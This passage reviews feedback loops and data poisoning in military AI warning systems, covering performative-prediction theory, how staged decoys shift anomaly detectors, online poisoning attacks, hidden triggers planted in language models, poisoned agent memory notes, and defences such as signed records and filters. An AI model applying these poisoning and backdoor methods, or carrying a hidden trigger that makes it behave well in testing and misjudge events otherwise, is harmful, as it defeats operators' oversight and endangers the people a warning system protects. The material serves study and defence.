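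Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models*, simulated this problem with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They assumed that doctors sometimes act on a model's warning and that this sometimes saves the patient, and they varied how often each happened. They set each model's threshold so that it always caught 90% of the patients who had the outcome, then measured specificity, the share of the other patients whom the model correctly left unflagged.

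A model that predicts death lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after a single retraining, probably because doctors had saved the patients with the clearest danger signs. Those signs therefore became less closely associated with death in the new data. To keep catching 90% of deaths, the retrained model had to flag many more patients who would survive. In the simulation by Adam and colleagues, by contrast, the doctors' response to a false alarm brought about the outcome that the model had wrongly predicted.

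One model can also make another less accurate. Vaid and colleagues found that a model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when it was trained after a model for acute kidney injury had been in use. When both were in use at once, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. An army could create the same problem if it used one model to steer convoys away from ambushes and trained another to predict mines on the same roads, because the roads that looked most dangerous would carry the fewest trucks.

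In all three scenarios, models trained later performed worse than the original, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Vaid and colleagues concluded that no way of updating a model seems to work everywhere. These results come from simulations of simple yes-or-no predictions, and real hospitals rarely know in advance how often doctors will follow a model or how much it will help. The percentages can't be carried over to a warning system, but even a loss at the low end would be serious there. If the radar network in the earlier examples lost 9% of its specificity, its false alarms would rise from about 100 a day to about 9,100.

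### Alerts that provoke the other side

A force on high alert sends out patrols, moves fuel and disperses its aircraft. An opponent may take this for preparation to attack and respond with the same measures. The model that raised the alarm then receives accurate data on military movements that its own alarm helped to cause.

The case for this loop rests on argument and on past crises, such as July 1914, when Germany mobilised within days of Russia's general mobilisation. Nobody seems to have measured it in a learning system. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, argue that commanders who see the effects of their actions only through the system that recommended those actions may infer outcomes instead of observing them. They expect the risk of escalation to rise as decisions come to depend on data "influenced by the system itself",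 but they offer no measurements or worked case.

An invented example shows how far the loop could go under simple assumptions. A model forecasts how many armoured columns an opponent will move near the border each week, and the army raises its readiness in proportion to the forecast. The opponent would move 10 columns a week if left alone, and it moves another 0.8 for every column in the forecast. A forecast of 10 therefore leads to 18 columns. Retraining raises the forecast to 18, which leads to 24.4, and the numbers climb until they level off at 50. The forecast is then accurate every week, but four fifths of the movement is a reaction to the army's readiness. If the opponent added 1.1 columns for every one in the forecast, the numbers would never level off.

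### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave such loops a common theory. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcomes that it is meant to predict. Let θ stand for a model's adjustable numbers and D(θ) for the distribution of events and outcomes that appears once the model is in use. Repeated retraining replaces the current model θ(t) with whichever model fits the data from its use best:

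θ(t+1) = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over events z drawn from D(θ(t))

Here ℓ is the loss, a measure of the model's error on one event. A model is stable if retraining it on the data that its own use produces gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if:

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε is the most the distribution of events can shift when the model's parameters change by one unit. The size of the shift is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if both were heaps of earth. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. When γ is large, the loss rises steeply on either side of the best model, so nearby models fit the data noticeably worse. β is the most the slope of the loss can change when either the model or an event changes by one unit.

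Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance at least a thousandfold. For a forecast of a single number with squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2, so ε has to be less than 1 for the forecast to settle. The forecast of armoured columns therefore settles if the opponent adds 0.8 columns for each column forecast, but not if it adds 1.1.

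The ambush example fails the condition badly. A change in the estimate from 21% to 19% stops the patrols and quadruples the ambushes, and an even smaller change across the threshold would do the same. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half, and 1 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever because no stable model exists. Alarm thresholds create such jumps wherever crossing them triggers a strong response.

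The theorem also requires the loss to be smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of the conditions fails. The loss of a neural network is generally not convex in its weights, so the theorem does not cover retraining a modern image-recognition model. It could cover the two-number recalibration described earlier if the developers add a small penalty for extreme values. With limited data, Perdomo and colleagues prove only that the model gets close to the stable one, and only if ε is less than half of γ/β. The number of examples their proof requires grows exponentially with the number of measurements per event.

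Training on older data as well as new data can stabilize a feedback loop. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, prove that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it also uses data collected under earlier versions of the model. In the ambush example, an estimate based on all past seasons would swing less and less and approach 20%. The army would send patrols in about two seasons out of three, and ambushes would average 20 a season, compared with 25 under the original cycle and 10 with steady patrols. The estimate would look stable and match the long-run frequency of ambushes, which could make the problem harder to notice.

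Convergence is therefore weak evidence that a model is useful. A stable model fits the data that its own use produces, as the forecast of 50 columns does, but it may be far from what would happen if nobody acted on it. It may not even have the smallest error. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, with numbers added here, an event would happen 60% of the time if the forecast were 50%, and each four-point increase in the forecast raises the event's frequency by one point. Retraining settles on a forecast of 63.3%, at which the event happens 63.3% of the time. A forecast of 70% would have a slightly lower average squared error, even though the event would then happen only 65% of the time, because an event further from even odds is easier to predict.

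Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable model and the model with the smallest error are close when the sensitivity is low and the loss is well behaved. But in a military system, searching directly for the smallest error could favour forecasts that provoke the events they predict. Neither this search nor the search for a stable model accounts for the harm the events themselves cause.

### When a model supplies its own labels

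A narrower loop arises when the model's outputs become labels for its next version but do not change the events. In *Data Feedback Loops*, each round of training adds m examples with labels from people and k with labels from the current model. Suppose that the model's outputs never differ from its training data by more than δ on some measure of bias, such as the share of tracks it labels harmless. Its bias can then never drift further from the original human-labelled data than:

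(m + k) / m × δ

The limit is 2δ if people label half of the new examples and 5δ if they label a fifth. Without any human labels, there is no limit.

The result depends on how the model labels doubtful cases. Suppose a third of the tracks with a certain radar echo are hostile and nothing in the data separates them from the rest. A model that always gives the most likely label will mark all of these tracks harmless in the new data. A model that instead labels a random third of them hostile will often be wrong about individual tracks but will preserve the proportion. In the paper's tests, a language model that chose its words partly at random was much more stable than one that searched for the most likely text. Over 13 rounds, the average number of quotation marks in its output, a sign of repetitive writing, rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with random choice and from 2.5 to 5.7 with the search.

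Tests on images show how much the initial error matters. An image classifier started with data in which half the pictures showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share it called dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points, and its overall accuracy had improved. Another model labelled people as male or female in pictures of activities, such as cooking, for which about 70% of the training labels were female. Its first version already labelled 90% of them female, so δ was about 20 points and the formula allowed any outcome up to 100%. After 16 rounds, the share had reached 97% when the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, and 95% when people labelled half of them.

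These limits assume that the mix of incoming pictures stays the same whatever the model does. A photo-tagging program may nearly meet this assumption, since its tags seldom affect which pictures people take. A warning system that redirects drones, prevents ambushes or provokes an opponent changes the incoming events as well, so the formula does not bound its errors.

### Signals the model does not influence

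*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, July 2026) gives a more optimistic result about strong loops. Hardt assumes that each outcome has a stable signal, which does not depend on the model, and a part that grows in proportion to the prediction. In the border example, the stable signal is the 10 columns that the opponent would have moved anyway. Hardt proves that repeated retraining can recover the pattern of the stable signal even when the model's influence is much larger, as long as the developers limit the size of the predictions. For example, if 90% of the clicks on a website depend on how prominently it displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, retraining eventually ranks items by quality.

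One form of restraint is a penalty on large predictions. Let s be the stable signal, r the opponent's reaction to each unit of the forecast, and c the size of the penalty. If r is not negative and is less than 1 + c, the forecast converges to:

s / (1 + c − r)

With s = 10, r = 1.1 and no penalty, the forecast of armoured columns grows without limit. With a penalty of c = 1, it settles at 11.1, while the opponent moves about 22 columns. Hardt emphasises that retraining preserves rankings but not absolute numbers. The penalised forecast could help a commander decide which sector to watch first, but the commander could not compare it with a threshold based on the harm of false alarms and missed attacks.

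Even the ranking can be wrong if the opponent reacts more strongly in some places than in others. Suppose it would otherwise move 10 columns in the north and 20 in the south, but adds 0.8 columns per forecast column in the north and only 0.2 in the south. Without a penalty, the forecasts settle at 50 for the north and 25 for the south, which is the wrong order. A penalty of 2 gives forecasts of 4.5 and 7.1, which restores the correct order in this case. The developers would need some idea of the opponent's reactions to know whether the penalty was large enough.

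The other form of restraint is to rescale the predictions to a fixed overall size after every round, which keeps only their relative sizes. Retraining then finds the stable pattern however strong the feedback is, provided the feedback is positive and equally strong everywhere. Stronger feedback makes this take longer. When the model's influence is nine times as strong as the stable signal, Hardt's bound on the remaining error in the pattern shrinks by 10% a round, so a tenfold reduction takes 22 rounds. Those rounds would take more than five years on the 90-day cycle that the 18th Airborne Corps used for Maven.

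Hardt extends the analysis to models that learn from a mixture of real data and their own outputs. If a fifth of the data in each round is real and the model trains only on the latest round, about 11% of its initial error remains after ten rounds. If it instead starts with one round's worth of data and keeps all the data it collects, about 66% remains, because the early mistakes stay in the training data. Discarding old data helps here because the calculation assumes an endless supply of new labels that are independent and correct. It did not help in the simulations by Adam and colleagues, where the new labels contained mistakes.

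An adversary may violate several of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires a stable signal, but an opponent who decides everything in response to the other side's posture may not provide one. It also requires the reaction to be proportional to the forecast, whereas a government may ignore ten small increases in readiness and mobilise after the eleventh. Hardt also assumes that every possible kind of event keeps appearing in the data. This condition fails when the drone stops visiting the north valley, which is one reason why the urn model can produce runaway feedback while Hardt's models converge. His main results are for training on unlimited data, but a warning system may have only a few confirmed attacks to learn from.

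### Estimating what would have happened without a response

The easiest remedy is to record each action with its outcome. A log for the two valleys would include every flight, even those that found nothing, so that developers could calculate finds per visit instead of total finds. A log for the supply road would show whether a patrol went out, when it arrived and how long it stayed. After two seasons of the ambush cycle, that log would show a risk of 10% with patrols and 40% without them. Vaid and colleagues conclude that hospitals may have to record when models are used. The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* reports that they also called for a system to track every patient whose care a prediction has affected.

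A log of actions is not enough to measure how well patrols work when commanders send them to the most dangerous places. Suppose that without patrols, 60% of one group of radio patterns would be followed by an ambush, and 20% of another. The army sends patrols only in response to the more dangerous group and prevents three quarters of those ambushes, cutting the rate to 15%. The log then shows ambushes after 15% of the patterns with a patrol and 20% of those without. Patrols appear to prevent only a quarter of ambushes because the two groups were not equally dangerous to begin with.

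Choosing at random when to withhold a patrol removes this bias. In the original ambush example, the army could send no patrol for a random 20 of the 100 appearances. It would expect 8 ambushes among those 20 (40%) and 8 among the other 80 (10%). That gap is about 2.6 times its standard error, so one season would usually be enough to show that patrols work. The test would lead to about six additional ambushes, far fewer than the 150 that ten seasons of careless recalibration would add.

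Few commanders would accept even six, and none would withhold a response to an apparent missile attack as a test. They can more easily randomise choices that they already consider close, such as whether to send a patrol at once or have a drone look first. They can also send a small share of reconnaissance flights to random places. These tests measure the difference between two reasonable actions, but they don't show how great the risk would be without any response.

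A randomised test may also take too long. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, a review of trial designs, notes that a medical trial typically takes at least a year, by which time developers may have replaced the model. Definitions can change too. International guidelines redefined sepsis in 2016, and models trained on the old definition performed erratically under the new one. A military trial would face the same difficulty if headquarters changed the definition of a confirmed attack during the trial.

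When nobody can randomise the response, developers have to estimate its effect from other evidence. If patrols prevent three quarters of ambushes, an observed ambush rate of 10% implies a rate of 40% without patrols, because 0.10 / (1 − 0.75) = 0.40. If patrols prevent half, the rate without them is 20%, and if they prevent four fifths, it is 50%. The army would need a fairly good estimate of how well patrols work before it could decide whether the risk is above its 20% threshold. It could get one from times when vehicle breakdowns kept patrols at base, as long as breakdowns are no more common when ambushes are likely. Storms would be less useful because they may also stop the enemy from attacking.

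When readiness provokes the opponent, Hardt's method can separate the reaction from the stable signal after only two rounds of retraining. The forecasts in the border example rose from 10 to 18 to 24.4. The strength of the reaction is the ratio of the second increase to the first, 6.4 / 8 = 0.8. Subtracting 0.8 × 10 from 18 leaves the stable signal of 10, the number of columns that the opponent would have moved anyway. Hardt notes that the method requires both the stable signal and the reaction to stay constant from one round to the next. If the opponent starts preparing an attack after the first round, and the number it would move anyway rises from 10 to 12, the forecasts run from 10 to 18 to 26.4. The method then gives a reaction of 1.05 and a stable signal of 7.5. An analyst relying on these figures would attribute the build-up to the army's own alert and conclude that the opponent had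 planned fewer movements than before.

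## How an adversary can poison the alarm record

A government that mobilises in response to another country's alert unintentionally changes the data that a warning system learns from its alarms. An adversary who knows that the system learns this way can poison the data by deliberately acting in a way that will make the system misjudge a later attack. The theory of data poisoning comes from computer science, and the experiments use small classifiers, web traffic and language models. The military evidence consists of warnings about what could happen and a disputed case from 1973, in which people did the learning.

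Evasion deceives the model without changing it. If a hostile drone's radar echo imitates a gull's, the drone may get through, but the model will score the next drone as it would have before. Poisoning changes what the model has learned, so it affects later events too. A single flight can do both if the disguised drone raises no alarm and the database records the flight as harmless. Training on that record then teaches the model to ignore similar drones.

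### What the adversary can reach

An adversary with the least access can only stage events that the sensors will see, such as decoy flights, exercises or bursts of radio traffic. This requires no password or spy, because the warning system collects the data itself. Developers who assemble training examples in a laboratory can choose their sources, but when a system trains on its own alarms, the opponent produces many of the examples.

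The radar signature in the earlier example appears 1,000 times a season, 300 of them hostile, and raises an alarm as long as the estimated risk is above 20%. Suppose crews now check every alarm. If the enemy adds 500 harmless flights with the same signature, the crews will record 500 more false alarms. The hostile share falls to 300 in 1,500, or 20%, and the alarms stop. Every verdict is right, and the 20% is accurate for that season. But the enemy controls the mix of harmless and hostile flights, and it can send only armed drones the following season.

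This works only if the staged events look like the real ones to the sensors. If the decoys are slightly slower than the armed drones, training on 500 labelled decoys improves the model's ability to tell the two apart. Exercises avoid this problem because the forces that rehearse an attack are often the ones that would carry it out.

An adversary that can influence verdicts needs fewer events. It might remove wreckage before a search party arrives, or pass a false explanation to an informant. In the same example, getting 100 of the 300 confirmed alarms recorded as false also lowers the share to 20%, the same effect as 500 staged flights. *Bolt Out of the Blue*, a 2018 War on the Rocks article by two staff members of the US National Defense University, describes a nuclear version. An enemy might persuade American officers that a large explosion at high altitude was a meteorite, exploiting their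 inclination to look for harmless explanations.

Someone inside the data pipeline, such as an employee of a labelling contractor or an intruder in the database, has the most access. This person can change measurements and verdicts together, delete inconvenient cases, and create examples that no physical event would produce. Someone who can replace the finished model doesn't need to touch the training data. These attacks require a break-in or a recruited insider, so ordinary security measures apply to them, but those measures don't stop an enemy from flying decoys in view of the radar.

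### What the adversary may want

An adversary may try to make the whole system less sensitive by causing false alarms, so that retraining or recalibration lowers its scores. War on the Rocks warns that officers will also hesitate to declare an emergency after false alarms "unknowingly contrived by the enemy". The article describes a "silent sensor syndrome" in the American system for detecting nuclear explosions, in which software misses real events because it waits for too many sensors to agree. It traces the problem to suppliers who also do the systems engineering and tend to require more of their own products, and says one result is an unhealthy emphasis on eliminating false alarms. An enemy who caused more false alarms could strengthen that emphasis.

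An adversary may instead teach the system to treat one signature as harmless while still detecting everything else. This narrower attack is harder to notice because the overall detection rate barely changes.

Flooding targets the people who judge whether alarms are real. The example radar network raises about 110 alarms a day, of which 9.5 are real. Suppose the crews can check 110 alarms a day and the enemy uses decoys to set off 1,000 more. If the crews choose at random, they will check about a tenth of the alarms and confirm about one real threat a day. If they then file the unchecked alarms as false, the record will show that fewer than 0.1% of alarms are real, when the true share is about 0.9%. Operators may also give up and switch the system off. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) mentions this danger in network defence.

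The last aim is to plant a hidden trigger, often called a backdoor. The trigger is a feature that makes the model misjudge any event carrying it, while the model behaves normally on all other events. Ordinary tests seldom include the trigger, so the model passes them. An insider can plant one by adding hostile examples that carry the trigger and are labelled harmless. An adversary who can only stage events might achieve something similar by giving all its harmless flights a mark that other traffic lacks, because the model could learn from correct verdicts that the mark means "harmless". Rosen and Anderson-Samways give the example of a military model that behaves well in testing but targets allied forces under certain conditions. They add that such behaviour can survive deliberate attempts to expose it.

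### How far staged data can move a running average

Kloft and Laskov calculated how much data an adversary needs to change what a detector treats as normal. Their detector describes each event by a list of measurements, which places it as a point in space. It keeps the average of about n past points, called the centre, and raises an alarm when a new point lies further than a distance r from it. When a point lies within r, the detector accepts it as normal and moves the centre slightly towards it:

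new centre = old centre + (new point − old centre) / n

The detector treats every event that raises no alarm as harmless, so it needs no verdicts. The adversary in the analysis knows the method and the current position of the centre. It can add points but can't alter existing ones, so its access is like that of an enemy who stages events. It wants the detector to accept an attack that now lies well outside the boundary.

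The adversary's best strategy is to place each new point at distance r from the current centre, in the direction of the intended attack. A point further out would raise an alarm, and a point closer in would move the centre less. Each such point moves the centre by r/n.

Suppose that the attack lies 4r from the centre, so that the centre has to move 3r before the detector will accept it. If n stays at 1,000 because the detector gradually forgets old points, this takes 3,000 points. If the detector remembers everything, n grows with each point and the steps get smaller: r/1,001, then r/1,002, and so on. After i points they add up to about:

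shift = r × ln(1 + i / 1,000)

A shift of 3r then takes about 19,000 points. The number of points needed grows in proportion to the shift when n is fixed, and exponentially when the detector never discards old points.

| Shift of the centre | Points needed, n fixed at 1,000 | Points needed, n growing from 1,000 | Share of data needed if harmless events continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1r | 100 | 105 | 9% |
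| 1r | 1,000 | 1,718 | 50% |
| 2r | 2,000 | 6,389 | 67% |
| 3r | 3,000 | 19,086 | 75% |

Kloft and Laskov also tried a detector that discards the old point most similar to the new one, which keeps its stored points more varied. The centre still moved in proportion to the number of planted points, and moved faster when each event had many measurements.

The last column of the table allows for harmless events, which pull the centre back. Let ν be the share of new points that the adversary supplies. On average, each new point pushes the centre outwards by νr/n. Once the centre has moved a distance D, the harmless points pull it back by an average of (1 − ν)D/n. The two effects balance when:

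D = νr / (1 − ν)

The expected shift can't exceed this limit, however long the attack lasts. An adversary who supplies 5% of the data can move the centre by only about 0.05r. The limit does not depend on n, which affects only how fast the centre moves. With n at 1,000 and ν at 5%, the centre covers about 61% of the possible distance during the first 1,000 new points. With n at 10,000, it needs 10,000 points to get as far.

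The proof assumes that the detector always accepts harmless points, even after the centre has moved away from some of them. In practice it would start to reject those points, and they would no longer pull on the centre. Kloft and Laskov therefore analysed a version that stops updating and returns to a safe state when false alarms exceed a set rate. If that rate is 0.5%, the limit for an adversary who controls 5% of the data rises only from 0.053r to 0.058r.

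They tested the theory on 2,950 ordinary web requests recorded at a German research institute and on 20 types of attack. When the adversary controlled all the new data, it had to replace at most 35% of a detector's 250 training points before the detector accepted the attack. This was easy because the attacks lay only 0.06r to 0.18r outside the boundary. When harmless traffic continued, they calculated that the adversary needed to supply between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic. In a simulation of one attack with a calculated share of 15.2%, the adversary failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

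A warning system that watches an opponent's forces gets all its data from that opponent, whereas an attacker would find it hard to produce even 5% of the traffic on a popular website with thousands of honest visitors. Suppose a detector monitors an enemy airfield that averages 40 flights a day, and raises an alarm when the count differs from the average by more than 10. An attack would take 80 flights in a day. If the detector's memory is equivalent to 100 days, the enemy can fly 10 more than the current average each day and raise that average to 70 in 300 days. By then it is flying about 80 times a day, so the attack would not raise an alarm. If the detector started with 100 days of data and never discarded any, the same deception would take over five years.

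The same is true of a record of verdicts. If 30% of the ordinary alarms on a signature are hostile, the enemy must fill a third of the record with harmless flights to lower the estimate to 20%. That takes about 34 flights if the estimate uses the latest 100 verdicts, and 334 if it uses the latest 1,000. The short window that lets a model keep up with drift therefore also lets the enemy poison the estimate with fewer flights.

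### Attackers who choose their moment

Adapting slowly later does little to protect a model that adapted too quickly at the start. Wang and Chaudhuri (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, studied simple classifiers that adjust their weights after each labelled example. They assumed that the attacker knew the learning method and any defences, and could see the whole stream of 400 examples in advance, including their order. The attacker could alter only a limited number of examples and had to keep every measurement within a permitted range.

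The data included images of handwritten digits, pictures of shoes and spam emails. In some tests the attacker wanted to ruin the final model, and in others to cause as many errors as possible during the run. Attackers who used the order of the data generally did more damage than those who ignored it or just reversed some labels. Ruining the final model was easier than causing errors throughout the run.

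The most vulnerable models were those whose updates shrank fastest. In the tests on digits, the first update of such a model was about 50 times as strong as the updates of a model that learned at a constant rate, and its updates stayed stronger for the first 50 examples. The attacker therefore concentrated on the beginning of the stream. Every model had started from weights trained on clean data, but a few large updates could undo that training. Kloft and Laskov's never-forgetting detector also makes smaller and smaller updates, but it starts with 1,000 clean points, so no new point has much influence. Poisoning is easier when a few examples can change a model substantially, which can happen because the model has a short memory or because its early updates are large.

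When the model learned at a constant rate and only the final version mattered, the attacker altered examples near the end of training. If a warning model learned from its verdicts in the order they arrived, a predictable release date would help such an attacker, because the examples just before the cut-off would have the most influence and the developers would have the least time to check them.

Being unable to see future data may limit real adversaries less than it seems. In Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, the attacker knows the current model, how it learns and all the data so far, but not the data to come. The attacker alters each item as it arrives, with a penalty that grows with the size of the change. It uses past data to predict likely future data, plans a series of alterations, carries out only the first, and then plans again.

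In a simulated stream of 500 points, the attacker tried to push a model's two group averages away from their true values. Its score combined the remaining distance from its target with the effort of altering the data, so lower was better. The score was 3,643 without an attack and 3,372 for an attacker who considered only the next step. An attacker who planned further ahead scored 1,265, less than 1% above the 1,256 of one who knew the entire future stream.

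Zhang and colleagues ran ten tests on real data, including medical records and handwritten digits. The planner did as well as the attacker with perfect foresight in all seven tests where it could look 80 steps ahead. In the other three it could look only 20 steps ahead and did worse. Successful attackers made large changes early, to move the model quickly, and then small ones to hold it in place. A defender who began looking after the first phase would see only the small changes.

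These results depend on conditions that few military adversaries could meet. Altering items between the sensor and the model requires access to the pipeline, whereas an enemy with decoys can only add events. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the unaltered data keep the same statistical pattern over time. Both papers tested small models, not neural networks like those that find vehicles in imagery.

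### Language models and stored notes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that large amounts of clean data do not dilute an attack that plants a hidden trigger in a language model, although the calculations for a running average suggest they should. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. As is usual, larger models were trained on more text, so the largest received over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

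They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. Each contained a passage of ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though those 250 made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

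In the running average, every harmless event pulls the centre back towards its old position. A likely reason the same doesn't happen with the language model is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so training on it does little to change how the model responds to the trigger. Adding millions more clean documents therefore does little to weaken the attack. Harmless events could be just as ineffective against an attack that used a rare radar signature, if the enemy had staged every example of that signature in the record.

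The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage of training that uses much less data. They trained one of Meta's Llama models to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when the researchers increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. This experiment is closer to the US Army's idea of fine-tuning models near the front. Souly and colleagues point out that outside contractors often supply fine-tuning data and that an adversary could infiltrate those contractors.

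Further training on clean text gradually weakened a different trigger, which made a model switch from English to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether triggers planted in the first stage of training survive the full process of turning a model into a usable assistant, and earlier studies disagree about this. The triggers in their study also caused simple behaviour. Teaching a model to misjudge one kind of military movement in one region may or may not take more documents.

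An adversary may be able to mislead an assistant built on a language model through the assistant's notes, without changing the model's weights. Some assistants, often called agents, keep notes on past tasks and consult them later. Suppose such an assistant writes a summary after each alarm, and the enemy stages three harmless convoys on the same road. The assistant may note that convoys on this road are routine supply runs. When a fourth convoy appears, the software retrieves the note, and the assistant tells the duty officer that the convoy is a routine supply run.

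Because of how these assistants work, poisoned notes differ from poisoned training data in two ways. A single note may be enough if the software retrieves it at the right moment, because it doesn't have to outweigh many other examples. People can also read a note and delete it, which they can't do with a lesson spread across billions of weights, though deletion becomes harder once the assistant has copied the note's conclusion into later summaries. The experiments by Souly and colleagues concern training and don't measure how often an attack on stored notes would succeed.

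### The Egyptian exercises of 1973

There is no publicly confirmed case of anyone poisoning a military model. Rosen and Anderson-Samways include poisoning and hidden triggers among failures that researchers have observed "in experimental settings", but they name no real case. War on the Rocks gives no example of an enemy contriving false alarms. The lack of known cases is weak reassurance, because a victim might not know of the attack and would have good reasons to keep quiet about it. An attack that used only staged events would leave a record full of correct verdicts and could look like ordinary drift.

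The best-known precedent involves intelligence analysts. In the spring of 1973, Israel saw signs that Egypt might go to war. It updated its war plans, shared its analysis with the White House and the CIA, and mobilised some reservists in May, but no attack came. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, after another build-up, and Israel had called up its reserves too late.

The Week's *Sadat cried wolf-wolf; Israel turned a deaf ear* (2026) presents Israel's complacency before the 1973 war as a success for Egyptian deception. On this reading, Egypt poisoned the record by staging events that led Israel to pay for a mobilisation, and the false alarm made the next warning less believable. Regular exercises could have had the same effect. According to The Cairo Review's *Israel and the United States Did Not See the 1973 War Coming*, Israeli intelligence explained the movements of early October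 as the Egyptian army's annual exercises. Each earlier exercise had been a real example of a build-up without an attack, so a detector trained on them might also have accepted the October build-up as normal.

Many historians give more weight to what Israel already believed. Shalom (2024) describes the usual account of this "preconception", in which Israeli officers assumed that Egypt knew it was militarily weaker and would not risk a crushing defeat. The Cairo Review traces the belief that an Egyptian attack was unlikely back to at least the ceasefire of August 1970, so the events of 1973 may have reinforced it but could not have created it. The equivalent in a model would be a low initial estimate of the risk, which can cause the model to miss an attack even if no one has poisoned its data.

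Historians also dispute whether the May mobilisation was a response to a false alarm. One account, based on minutes from the period, is that Israel called up the reservists for an Independence Day parade in Jerusalem, and that the other measures were long-term. In this account, the spring alarm arose because Libyan and Iraqi aircraft had reached Egypt in April. Israeli intelligence had assumed that Egypt would not fight until it could strike inside Israel, and the aircraft seemed to give it that ability. If this account is right, Israel reacted to a real change in Egypt's strength, and the story that a costly mobilisation discredited later warnings is much less convincing.

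The earlier alarm had not made everyone less alert. About a day before the war, five of the six senior military intelligence analysts who covered Egypt and Syria reportedly thought war was certain or highly likely. The country's leaders saw only the official estimate and did not know these analysts disagreed with it. At least part of the failure was therefore that the analysts' warning did not reach the leaders, and retraining on better verdicts would not have fixed that.

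The spring alarm would also have been hard to label correctly, because Egypt might have been bluffing, training, or preparing an attack that it then postponed. In May 1973 Israel had no reliable way to tell which. A database that recorded all three as "false alarm" would teach a model to discount the preparations for a real attack.

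## Defences against poisoned updates

Developers can make false records harder to insert, limit how far any group of examples changes the model, and check each new version before it enters service. Deleting misleading examples isn't enough to protect a model if an enemy's exercises look the same as its real preparations. In 2024 Jennifer Swanson, the US Army's software acquisition chief, asked how anyone could know that a system that keeps learning had not been fed poisoned data. According to Breaking Defense's *‘Poisoned’ data could wreck AIs in wartime, warns Army software acquisition chief*, she did not think the army's data was poisoned at that point. But she said the army had asked roughly a hundred companies how to run a secure machine-learning pipeline, and they had no ready answer.

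Most evidence on defences comes from proofs and tests on small public data sets. No armed force appears to have published a test of them on a warning system. In a hypothetical example, 20 air-defence units send their alarms and verdicts to one central team, which retrains the model for all of them.

### Signed records

A digital signature is a number that a device computes from a record and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check which device signed the record and whether it has changed since. In the 20-unit network, the radar could sign its measurements, the software could sign the score and model version, and the operator could sign the verdict and the evidence for it. If each signature also covers the earlier ones, nobody can move a genuine verdict to a different track. The training program then accepts only records with a complete set of valid signatures.

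Someone could still delete confirmed alarms without breaking any signature, so each unit also has to number its records. A jump from record 4,117 to record 4,119 then shows that a record is missing.

These checks stop an intruder who edits the database or adds invented tracks. They depend on secret keys and honest key holders, so a bribed operator can still sign false verdicts with a valid key. Staged events also pass every check. The 500 decoy flights in the earlier example really happened and received correct verdicts, so all their records would carry valid signatures.

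Provenance, the record of where data came from, also matters when an analysis mixes sources. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* reports that the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system with access to signals intelligence and open sources led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. If every item were labelled with its origin, analysts could see how much of such a conclusion depended on material that anyone can publish. Provenance matters for test data too. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* cites 2025 guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which treats the data for developing, testing and operating a model as one supply chain.

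### Filters for suspicious examples

Records with valid signatures can next go through a filter, a program that measures how unusual each example is and discards those above a cutoff. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2019), in *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning*, compared three filters on a simple classifier that adjusts its weights after every example:

- The size filter limits the overall magnitude of an example's measurements.
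- The distance filter compares each example with the average of its labelled class, so a track labelled "gull" has to resemble the average gull.
- The slab filter counts only differences along the line between the two class averages. If gulls and drones fly at the same average height but at different speeds, it ignores height and discards any "gull" whose speed is far from a gull's.

The researchers calculated the class averages from clean data that the attacker could not alter, but the attacker knew the filter and its cutoff. The test data were tumour records, film reviews, handwritten digits and pictures of bags and sandals. When the attacker supplied 10% of the examples, the slab filter was the most effective on all four data sets. The size filter was the least effective, because the attacker could always push the model in the intended direction despite it.

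Filters also remove honest examples. The error rate was usually lowest when the filter kept 70% or 90% of them, since stricter filters slowed learning and looser ones let in too much poisoned data. In a warning system, a filter that discards the most unusual tenth of the examples could remove every recording of a new weapon.

Wang and colleagues also analysed a defence in which the attacker chooses the events but an honest annotator labels them. An enemy who stages decoy flights and lets the crews judge them correctly is in the same position as this attacker. The researchers prove that the attacker can still move the model quickly if the permitted events, correctly labelled, shift it in the direction the attacker wants. Under other conditions, the attack fails however many events the attacker supplies.

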